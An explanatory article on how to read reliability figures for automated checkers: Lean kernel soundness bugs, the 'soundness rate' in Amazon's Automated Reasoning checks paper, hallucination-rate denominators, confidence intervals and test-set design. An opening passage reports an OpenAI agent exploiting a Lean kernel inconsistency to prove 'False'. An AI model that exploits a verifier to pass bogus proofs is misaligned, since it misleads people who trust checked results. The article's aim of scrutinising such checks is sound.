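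Proof checkers such as Lean are more exposed, because the untrusted party writes the formal proof. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug let a malicious program prove anything, but it did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture became known six days later, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that it affected comparator too.

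The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists several more soundness fixes from August, including one for a bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. The Lean kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal was sound but incomplete, so it could confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel also cached earlier results and chained them, so its answer about a and c depended on what it had checked before. An OpenAI agent exploited this inconsistency in two ways to prove "False". The independent checker nanoda rejects both exploits, but it accepted a bogus proof based on another of the August bugs.

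Soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes.

Rushby wrote in 2009 that, to his knowledge, no false claim had "escaped" from a verification system into wider use. The Collatz disproof came close, since it was public for three days before Gopinathan reported the bug, though there is no sign that anyone relied on it. A purported solution to a famous problem invites scrutiny, so a bogus proof of a dull lemma that everyone already believed could have lasted much longer.

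So the third hazard is more realistic than it was in 2009, at least where an AI system or a dishonest person writes the proofs. But even in Lean, formalization still looks like the bigger problem. The mismatches that Xena counted between OpenAI's papers and their Lean code arose without anyone exploiting a bug.

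## Work out which fraction the percentage reports

An and colleagues tested Automated Reasoning checks on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies. By their labels, 377 of the answers were valid and 186 were not. To allow for differences between runs, the researchers put each pair through the system three times, which makes 1,689 decisions. In the strictest setting, where all three translations have to agree, the counts were:

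| | Checker approves | Checker refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item is valid** | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| **Item is invalid** | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| **Total** | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

The "over 99% soundness" figure comes from these counts, and so do four other percentages that give very different impressions of the system:

| Measure | Fraction | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
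| Soundness rate | 1 − false approvals / all decisions = 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% | How often does a request get through without a false approval? |
| False approval rate | false approvals / invalid items = 10/558 | 1.8% | If an answer is wrong, how likely is the checker to approve it? |
| Precision | correct approvals / all approvals = 169/179 | 94.4% | If the checker approves an answer, how likely is the answer to be right? |
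| Recall | correct approvals / valid items = 169/1,131 | 14.9% | If an answer is right, how likely is the checker to approve it? |
| Accuracy | correct decisions / all decisions = 717/1,689 | 42.4% | How often does the checker make the right decision? |

The first three measures all depend on the same ten false approvals, which are 0.6% of all decisions, 1.8% of the invalid items and 5.6% of the approvals. If there had been no false approvals, the soundness rate and precision would both have been 100%, and the false approval rate would have been zero. Logicians never had to choose between these fractions because a system that is sound in their sense makes no false approvals, and the choice matters only for a checker that does make them.

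The accuracy figure looks terrible, since a checker that approved every answer would have scored 67%. But accuracy gives false refusals and false approvals equal weight, and this system made 96 times as many false refusals as false approvals. Accuracy is the wrong measure here because An and colleagues built the system for regulated industries, where wrongly telling a customer "you qualify at 0% interest" does more damage than sending a correct answer back for another look.

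### Why the Amazon paper divides by all decisions

An and colleagues chose the soundness rate over precision as their main measure. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and say they want to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. They can read this directly from the soundness rate. If an operator's traffic resembled the test set, 10,000 requests would produce about 59 false approvals, and the operator could plan for that many complaints. The measure also fits the way engineers describe reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three.

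They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and is incomplete on its own, so they also report recall. They argue that low recall means more deferrals, not more failures, because a refused answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a human agent. That is reasonable, but deferrals create extra work, and in this test the system refused 89% of everything it received, including 85% of the correct answers.

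The paper also shifts between precision and soundness. Its introduction describes precision when it says that a guardrail should let staff rely on a chatbot by "ensuring that when it reports an answer as valid, it actually is". Later it argues that at 99.4% soundness, "Valid" verdicts are trustworthy enough to reduce the burden of review. But a manager deciding whether to stop reviewing approved answers needs to know how many of them are wrong, which was 1 in 18 here. The error rate implied by the soundness figure is only 1 in 169, because its denominator also includes the 1,510 answers that the system refused. Someone who read "99.4% soundness" as "99.4% of approvals are right" would underestimate the errors by a factor of nine.

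### What a checker can score without reading anything

The soundness rate depends on two things: how many of the submitted items are invalid (the base rate), and how many of those the checker approves. To separate them, multiply and divide by the number of invalid items:

false approvals / all decisions = (invalid items / all decisions) × (false approvals / invalid items)

The left side is one minus the soundness rate. The right side is the base rate times the false approval rate. So:

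**soundness rate = 1 − base rate × false approval rate**

In the Amazon test, the base rate was 558/1,689, or 33%, and the false approval rate was 1.8%. Their product is 0.6%, which gives a soundness rate of 99.4%.

A checker that refuses everything has a soundness rate of 100%, higher than any system scored on this test set. A checker that approves everything has a false approval rate of 100%, so its soundness rate is one minus the base rate. On this test set that is 67%, so soundness rates can only fall between 67% and 100%.

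The range of possible scores narrows when fewer answers are invalid. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are invalid, the worst possible score is 99%. Its operator could approve every answer automatically and still meet Amazon's target of at least 99% soundness.

The same target can therefore be demanding or trivial, depending on what share of the items are invalid. On the Amazon test set, a checker reaches 99% only if it approves fewer than about 3% of the invalid items, or at most 16 of the 558. It could approve a fifth of the invalid items if they made up 5% of the set, but only one in 80 if they made up 80%.

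You can learn very little about how well a checker catches errors from its soundness rate unless you also know the base rate of invalid items. A score of 99.4% could mean a false approval rate of 0.6% if every item submitted was invalid, or 100% if only 0.6% of them were.

Even on the Amazon test set, a checker could reach 99% by approving 3% of items at random. Its recall would be 3%, and its precision would be 67%, the same as the share of valid items in the test set. Automated Reasoning checks did far better. Only 10 of the system's 179 approvals were false, compared with about 59 if it had approved items at random. Its precision and false approval rate, rather than the 99% figure, are the evidence that it can tell valid answers from invalid ones.

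### How precision changes with the base rate

Precision also depends on the base rate, and much more steeply. If b is the base rate, then:

precision = (1 − b) × recall / [(1 − b) × recall + b × false approval rate]

The numerator is the share of all items that are valid and approved. The denominator is that share plus the share of all items that are invalid and approved. The following table uses the recall and false approval rate from the Amazon test and changes only the base rate, with counts for 10,000 requests.

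| Invalid items | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,420 | 9 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 33% | 1,001 | 59 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| 80% | 299 | 143 | 98.6% | 68% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the soundness rate falls by just over one percentage point, which few buyers would notice, but the share of approvals that are wrong rises from about 1 in 160 to about 1 in 3. Precision falls this fast because the number of invalid answers that could be wrongly approved grows as the number of valid answers shrinks.

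Even with a commercial chatbot, the base rate could be 80% if the company sends the checker only answers that another tool has flagged as doubtful, since most of those may well be wrong. Staff would then be relying on approvals that are right about two times in three.

A buyer should therefore ask for the false approval rate and the recall, then combine them with an estimate of the base rate in their own traffic. The two rates may not carry over to that traffic, because An and colleagues made most of their invalid answers by mechanically altering valid ones, and a real chatbot's mistakes could be easier or harder to catch.

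Asking for the four counts is better still, because a buyer can then also check the seller's arithmetic. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, the system made 62 decisions using a policy model that nobody had vetted. It wrongly approved 2 of the 18 invalid items, which is a false approval rate of 11.1%, but the paper reports 8.7%. The same two errors give a soundness rate of 96.8% when measured against all 62 decisions, and a precision of 84.6% when measured against the 13 answers the system approved.

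### How much of the score comes from approving less

An and colleagues compared their system with several alternatives on the main test set. Some were language-model judges, which read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without using formal logic. These ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Others were tools for detecting made-up or unsupported claims, such as SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses. The comparison also included LINC, an earlier system that translates text into first-order logic and passes it to a theorem prover.

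| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
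| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| FACTS Grounding prompt, judging whole responses | 991 | 274 | 83.8% | 78.3% | 87.6% |

In these eight rows, recall rises at every step as soundness falls. Precision behaves differently. The judge with extended thinking has almost the same precision as Automated Reasoning checks in its strictest setting, and it approves nearly four times as many correct answers. Its soundness rate is still clearly lower. A second way of splitting the soundness rate explains why:

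1 − soundness rate = share of items approved × share of approvals that are wrong

For Automated Reasoning checks, this is 10.6% × 5.6%, or 0.6%. For the judge, it is 39.7% × 7.3%, or 2.9%. The judge makes about five times as many false approvals, mainly because it approves far more often and partly because its approvals are slightly less reliable.

Suppose an operator kept a random 179 of the judge's 671 approvals and discarded the rest. On average, about 13 of the remaining approvals would be false. The judge would then have a soundness rate of 99.2% and a recall of 14.7%, and it would meet Amazon's target. A system can therefore reach 99% soundness by refusing more, without getting any better at recognising errors.

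The same calculation helps assess the vote among translators. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, cut false approvals from 27 to 10 and correct approvals from 317 to 169. An and colleagues present the drop in false approvals as a gain in soundness from 98.4% to 99.4%. But if approvals from the single-translation version had been discarded at random until 179 remained, the same total as with the vote, about 14 of them would have been false. So roughly three-quarters of the improvement comes from approving less, and the rest from the vote removing a larger share of false approvals than of correct ones. With counts this small, the difference between 14 and 10 could easily be luck.

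A fixed threshold can also exaggerate small differences. Only Automated Reasoning checks and LINC met the 99% target in the main comparison. In a separate experiment with 1,566 decisions, An and colleagues gave three language-model judges the automatically generated rules instead of the policy document. The judges scored 98.9% with a recall of 24.7%, much higher than the recall of Automated Reasoning checks in the main comparison. With three fewer false approvals, the judges would have met the target too.

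### Failures to give any verdict

LINC has the best soundness rate and precision in the table, with a single false approval. But it could not turn the text into logic in 696 of the 1,689 decisions (41%), and gave no verdict in those cases. Its four counts still add up to 1,689, so these failures must have been counted as refusals. By that method, a program that crashed on every input would have a soundness rate of 100%.

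For LINC, the convention makes little difference to soundness. If we leave the failures out, there is one false approval in 993 decisions, so soundness still rounds to 99.9%. The effect on recall could be larger. The paper doesn't give the number of failures on valid answers, but its counts imply that LINC approved between 7.6% and 17.2% of the valid answers on which it reached a verdict.

The effect is much bigger for Logic-LM, another system that combines a language model with a solver. It failed to give a verdict in 1,149 decisions, more than two-thirds of the total, and made 33 false approvals in the other 540. Its soundness rate is 98.0% if those failures count as refusals and 93.9% if they are excluded. Automated Reasoning checks had only five such failures in its strictest setting, so its score is about the same either way.

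Counting failures as refusals makes sense for an operator, since an answer without a verdict doesn't go out as approved, but it is less informative for someone who wants to know how well the logic works. *Prove What You Can* (2026), a paper on judging whether one text follows from another, instead describes a system that breaks an argument into steps and tries to prove each one. If the system can't translate or prove a step, it leaves that step out of the validated set but doesn't treat the failure as evidence against the conclusion. It then divides the number of proved steps by the number of all steps and labels the argument as fully, partially or not validated. Failed steps lower the label because they still count in the total.

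### The same word with other counts behind it

Other researchers use "soundness" for different fractions. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, which checks whether a language model's output follows its instructions. An instruction might ask for a text on a certain topic, in a positive tone, with a set number of words. NSVIF uses a language model to split the instruction into constraints. It writes a small program to check each constraint that code can check, such as word count, and asks a language model to judge constraints such as tone. The SMT solver Z3 then combines the results.

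Su and colleagues measure soundness by false approvals (false positives) and completeness by false refusals (false negatives). They tested NSVIF on 820 outputs, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 didn't. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, NSVIF made 23 false approvals and 18 false refusals, which they report as 2.80% and 2.20% of all 820 outputs. The false approval rate is 23/429, or 5.4%, because it counts only the outputs that didn't follow their instructions. A reader could easily mistake the 2.80% for this rate.

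By Amazon's definition, NSVIF has a soundness rate of 97.2% and would miss the 99% target. Yet its precision is 94.2%, almost identical to the 94.4% for Automated Reasoning checks. The soundness rates differ because NSVIF approved 48% of its items, while Automated Reasoning checks approved 11%. NSVIF's recall was 95.4%, compared with 14.9% for Automated Reasoning checks. Two checkers whose approvals are almost equally reliable can therefore have quite different soundness rates. We can't tell from these numbers which system is better, because the two tests involve different tasks, and checking a word count is easier than interpreting a refund policy.

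The counts also made it possible to investigate individual errors. In all 23 false approvals, GPT-4.1 had altered the text it was supposed to copy exactly into the checking program. The program correctly approved the altered version, which followed the instruction, but the original text did not follow it.

*Position* (2026) uses a third convention. It argues that systems for solving constraint problems need a symbolic checker to make the final decision. It calls soundness "probabilistic" when the checker is a trained neural network, and says that even strong networks have false-accept rates too high for its limit of under 1% violations. A false-accept rate usually means the share of invalid items that a checker accepts. If the paper uses the term this way, a 1% limit would be about three times as strict as 99% soundness on Amazon's test set, and Automated Reasoning checks would fail it with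 a false-accept rate of 1.8%.

### A "hallucination rate" that leaves out the correct answers

The choice of denominator matters just as much for a widely quoted score of language models themselves. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. The benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, tests what a model can recall without search tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as:

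hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This fraction measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, so it leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, which doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

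The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, in which correct answers add points, wrong answers subtract them and refusals count for nothing. Together with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), these figures are enough to work out roughly what share of *all* questions each model gets wrong:

| Model | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
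|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4–5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, so this denominator is smaller, and its wrong answers make up a larger share of it. On tasks like this test, a user would expect fewer false statements from Fable 5.2.

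*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news article about an earlier version of the firm's rankings, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". The next sentence reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview achieved 54% accuracy with an 88% hallucination rate. If both were shares of all answers, they would add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

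Artificial Analysis (2025) gives a good reason for measuring this, arguing that tests which reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models to guess at every question. But this rate has the same weakness as the soundness rate: a model can improve its score by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Its hallucination rate would therefore be zero. Something close to this happens in practice with LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that is among the three best on the firm's list with a rate of 8%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* guards against this by scoring accuracy separately in the firm's overall index, where accuracy carries twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

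## Check how much the number of tests can support

An and colleagues counted 10 false approvals in 1,689 decisions, or 0.6%. With different but similar questions, the count might have been 6 or 15. The 0.6% is an estimate of the underlying error rate, so a buyer needs to know how far off it could be.

### A range for the true error rate

Suppose the checker's true rate of false approvals is 1% of decisions, the most that Amazon's 99% target allows. In 1,689 independent decisions, it would make about 17 false approvals on average, but it would make 10 or fewer by chance about one time in 20. Ten errors therefore rule out a rate of 2% but not 1%, because a checker with a 2% rate would make 10 or fewer errors in less than one in 100,000 tests of this size.

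A 95% confidence interval contains the rates that a result doesn't rule out in this way, allowing 2.5% for luck in each direction. If researchers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For 10 errors in 1,689 independent decisions, the interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.1%. The true soundness rate could be anywhere from about 98.9% to 99.7%, so the test doesn't quite establish "over 99%".

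The same ten errors leave more uncertainty when the denominator is smaller. For the 179 approvals, the interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 10%. If a manager stops reviewing approved answers, between one in 33 and one in 10 of them might be wrong.

The range depends on which formula is used. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate p, where the standard error for n tests is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the Amazon test this gives 0.2% to 0.96%, which would just exclude 1%. But the method assumes that the results of repeated tests would form a symmetrical bell curve, which isn't true when errors are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the method on simulated tests with known answers. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a system makes no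 errors, the textbook interval has zero width, as though the true rate were certainly zero. The paper recommends either a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which gives the 0.3% to 1.1% above, or a simple Bayesian calculation. It warns about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but a much larger test with only ten errors has the same problem.

Official guidance now recommends that evaluators publish such ranges. NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026, and ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, makes the same recommendation to outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). An and colleagues' main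 results table has no error bars, but it includes the counts, so readers can calculate their own.

### Repeated runs and related questions

The 1,689 decisions were not independent, because each of the 563 items went through the system three times. If the system misreads an answer once, it may well misread it again, so three runs of one item provide less information than single runs of three different items.

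*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a "clustered" standard error for results that come in groups. For the Amazon test, the calculation subtracts the average of 0.018 errors per item from each item's error count, squares the differences, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by 1,689.

If the ten errors came from ten different items, each wrongly approved once, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, the same as for independent decisions. But they could also have come from only four items, three of them wrongly approved on every run and the fourth on one run. The standard error is then 0.31 points, nearly as large as for a test of 563 decisions rather than 1,689. With 563 decisions and the same 0.6% error rate, Wilson's formula gives an interval of about 0.2% to 1.6%. The range for wrong approvals would also widen, from 3–10% to about 2–15%.

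The items are related to one another as well. They consist of 391 original answers, drawn from 59 source documents, and 172 altered versions of those answers. A single mistranslated rule can affect every question that depends on it. A standard approximation for groups of equal size divides the number of decisions by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per group and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same group. The Amazon test has about 29 decisions per document. If the correlation were 0.1, a figure invented for illustration, the 1,689 decisions would be equivalent to about 450 independent ones, and the interval would run from 0.2% to 1.8%. When Miller recalculated the error bars for two reading tests to account for grouping, they became three times as wide for DROP, which has many questions about each passage, but only 10% wider for RACE-H.

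Running each item more times would not solve the problem. Miller splits the uncertainty into variation between questions and random variation between runs of the same question, and extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer needs the second measure, which has a wider interval, because customers' questions will differ from the 563 in the test.

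### What zero errors can show

If a checker has an error rate of p, the probability that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free run of 300 tests therefore rules out rates above 1% at 95% confidence.

More generally, if n independent tests find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The rule puts the whole 5% allowance for luck on one side because the true rate can't be lower than a measured rate of zero. The table shows how many independent tests are needed to support a claim at 95% confidence.

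| Claim | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | about 300 | about 470 |
| At least 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| At least 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Each extra nine requires ten times as many tests, and which tests count depends on the claim. Every decision counts toward a claim about the soundness rate. Only invalid items count toward a claim that the checker approves at most 1% of invalid items, so the test must include 300 of them. A claim that 99% of approvals are right requires 300 approvals, and a checker that approves 11% of what it receives would have to process about 2,800 items to produce them.

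### The airline case

In the test on Ryanair's refund policy, the unvetted policy model led to 2 false approvals in 62 decisions, or 96.8% soundness. The vetted model led to no false approvals, which An and colleagues report as 100% soundness.

With no errors in 62 tests, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. The soundness rate after vetting could therefore be as low as 95.3%, which is below the score before vetting. Only the 18 invalid items could have produced a false approval. If the vetted system approved 15% of invalid answers, it would still make no errors on 18 of them about one time in 19, so a false approval rate of 15% cannot be ruled out at 95% confidence.

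The vetters had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules, and a system should do well on questions that its developers used to fix it. The vetters did not use the held-out tests, which were about a third of the total. If these had the same mix as the rest, about six were invalid, and six correct refusals can't exclude a false approval rate of 39%.

Vetting probably helped. Recall rose from 11 of the 44 valid items to 20, a much larger change than the fall in false approvals from two to none. If vetting had no effect and each of those false approvals was equally likely to occur before or after it, both would occur before it one time in four.

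### Error rates too low to test

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where the required error rates are far lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure is too little evidence for a good estimate.

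Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the process enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which each bug that testers removed made the next one rarer. If one program's trend continued, its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

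t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. By the same formula, a checker that has made 3,000 decisions without a false approval has an even chance of making the next 3,000 without one. An operator who wants a 99% chance of no false approvals can rely on the checker for only about 30 more decisions.

An observer who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable can be more confident, but that belief needs evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A seller with five successful deployments could claim a 6 in 7 chance that the sixth will succeed, and even that assumes the sixth customer's policy is no harder to formalize than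 the others.

Checkers of written answers have an advantage over flight-control programs because they can process test inputs faster than they receive real ones. Butler and Finelli noted that testing can establish very low error rates for such systems, but left them out because their paper was about real-time systems, which these usually aren't. A company chatbot might answer only a few thousand questions a day. Automated Reasoning checks take 5 to 15 seconds per answer, so 30,000 tests would take at most about five days, even one at a time.

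Someone also has to decide the right verdict for each test, which takes much longer. At five minutes per item, labelling 30,000 items would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Rushby puts the practical limit of statistical testing at error rates of about 1 in 10,000, which is about where the table above ends. A seller who claims a much lower rate needs a proof or another argument that doesn't rely on counting errors.

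### Wrong labels

A test compares the checker's verdicts with reference labels, some of which may be wrong. Wrong labels matter little if the checker makes many errors, but a low error rate can easily be smaller than the share of wrong labels. Suppose a perfect checker approves half of all items, and 1% of the items it approves are mislabeled "invalid". It would score 99.5% despite making no errors.

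Wrong labels can also hide errors. The Amazon test counted 169 approvals as correct. If seven of those answers were invalid, there would be 17 false approvals instead of 10, and the soundness rate would fall just below 99%. Each item ran three times, so three mislabelled items could be enough to cause this drop.

An and colleagues turn valid answers into invalid ones by, for example, removing a condition, but this can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a customer writes that she is 70 and asks whether she gets a senior discount, and the original answer is "Yes, if you are over 65". Removing the condition leaves "Yes", which is still correct because she has already given her age. If that answer is labeled "not valid", a checker that approves it will be marked wrong.

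Having several people label each item helps, but it may take more people than most projects use. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) found that for many common measures, even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for reliable comparisons. A safeguard that takes less work is to have experts re-examine every approval in the test, including those counted as correct. In the Amazon test, they would read at most 179 answers rather than all 563.

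### Settings chosen on the test set

A checker usually has adjustable settings, such as how many translations must agree. If its makers try many settings on the test set and publish the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose a checker's true error rate is 1.5%, so it doesn't meet a 99% target. On 563 independent items, it has about a 15% chance of scoring over 99%. If its makers try ten equally bad settings, and the errors under each setting are independent, the chance that at least one scores over 99% is about 80%. In practice, a checker makes many of the same errors under different settings, so the real chance would be lower than 80%, but still higher than 15%.

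The solution is to choose the settings on one set of items and measure the error rate on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists failing to do this among "the most common and consequential mistakes" in setting up tests of what a model can do. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, though it adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For example, 30% of 563 items is 169, and even a perfect score on 169 items can't support a claim of 99%.

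Statistical learning theory offers an alternative for developers who can't spare a separate set. It provides bounds that hold for all the settings at once. The simplest combines the rule of three with the union bound. A setting with a true error rate above r gets through n tests without an error with probability at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−rn). If there are M settings, the chance that any of the bad ones does so is at most M times as large. Setting this to 5% gives:

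r = ln(20 × M) / n

With one setting, the numerator is 3.0, as in the rule of three. With ten settings it is 5.3, and with a thousand it is 9.9. A developer who tries a thousand settings and finds one with no errors therefore needs about 990 tests, instead of 300, to support a claim of 99%. The increase is modest because the numerator grows with the logarithm of the number of settings. But the developer has to count every candidate setting, including those left out of the published results.

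Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can set the threshold so that the false approval rate has a guaranteed limit. A developer collects n items known to be invalid and records the checker's confidence score for each. The checker then approves a new item only if its score is higher than all n. If the new item is invalid and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so the chance that it ranks first is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 invalid items, the chance of a false approval is at most 1% however bad the checker is, though a bad checker would approve very little.

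This 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 items that the developer might have collected. The threshold from any one set has about a 5% chance of letting through more than 3% of invalid items, by the same rule of three (3/99 is about 3%). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% still needs about 300 invalid items.

The method also needs scores that separate correct approvals from false ones. With three translators, the confidence score in Automated Reasoning checks can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. All ten false approvals in the strictest setting had the top score, so no higher threshold would remove them. To guarantee a false approval rate of 1%, the developers would need a finer score, perhaps from more translators.

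The learning-theory bounds and conformal prediction work for any checker, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. In their standard forms, both assume that the test items and future inputs are drawn at random from the same population. A threshold calibrated on mechanically altered answers therefore comes with no guarantee for the mistakes a real chatbot makes.

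## Compare the test cases with the cases met in use

A larger test narrows the range around a measured error rate, but the range applies only to inputs like those in the test. If customers ask different questions, or the chatbot makes different mistakes, the error rate in use can fall well outside that range.

### The operational profile

An operational profile is the mix of inputs that a system meets in real use, with the frequency of each kind. The idea comes from software reliability engineering, where John Musa explained it in a 1993 article. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies it to services built on language models. For a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same input, the calculation is:

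P(false approval) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is the probability that x comes next, and F(x) is 1 if the checker falsely approves x and 0 if it doesn't. Because P depends on the people using the checker, the checker has no error rate until someone specifies how likely each input is.

Suppose an airline's policy model has one wrong rule, about denied boarding, and the checker approves every wrong answer that relies on it. If the chatbot gives such an answer in one conversation in 10,000, the rule causes one false approval per 10,000 conversations. At a desk that handles overbooked flights, the chatbot might give such an answer in one conversation in 50, and with the same checker the rule would cause 200 false approvals per 10,000.

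These frequencies can be extremely uneven. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Testers who want to find faults should therefore concentrate on hard and strange cases, but estimating an error rate requires cases in the proportions of real use, or a way to correct for the difference.

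*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the test set has the same mix of cases as actual use. The mix can greatly affect accuracy. In an experiment that Zhao describes, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions were like those in the first test and the rest were like those in the second, the user would see an accuracy of about 87%. A user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

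Customers also word the same question in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. A test with one tidy wording per question leaves out the typos and half-finished sentences that customers type.

### How the Amazon test set was made

An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about written policies in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They took 391 questions with answers from human annotators. The annotators had marked 14 as unanswerable, and the other 377 answers became the valid items.

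Most of the 186 invalid items are altered copies of valid ones. The examples below are invented and start from the correct answer "Yes, if you have a year's service".

| Type of invalid item | How the researchers made it | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated claim or wrong condition | Reverse the answer but keep the conditions | "No, if you have a year's service" | 112 |
| Missing condition | Delete the condition | "Yes" | 56 |
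| Unanswerable question | Keep the item from the original collection | – | 14 |
| Contradictory conditions | Merge a "yes" and a "no" under the same conditions | "Yes and no, if you have a year's service" | 4 |

This method takes little effort and usually supplies the correct label automatically. But An and colleagues warn that such items "may not fully capture the kinds of errors real LLMs produce in practice", and they list tests on naturally occurring errors as future work. None of the alterations they describe would produce, for example, an invented fee or an arithmetic slip in the middle of an otherwise correct answer.

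Some real errors may be harder to catch than these test errors. A chatbot may overlook an exception on page 12 of a policy because the document is confusing, and the language model that writes the policy model reads the same document. If both overlook the exception, the checker approves the wrong answer. Reversing a "yes" by rule doesn't depend on what language models find confusing, so it won't produce many of these shared mistakes.

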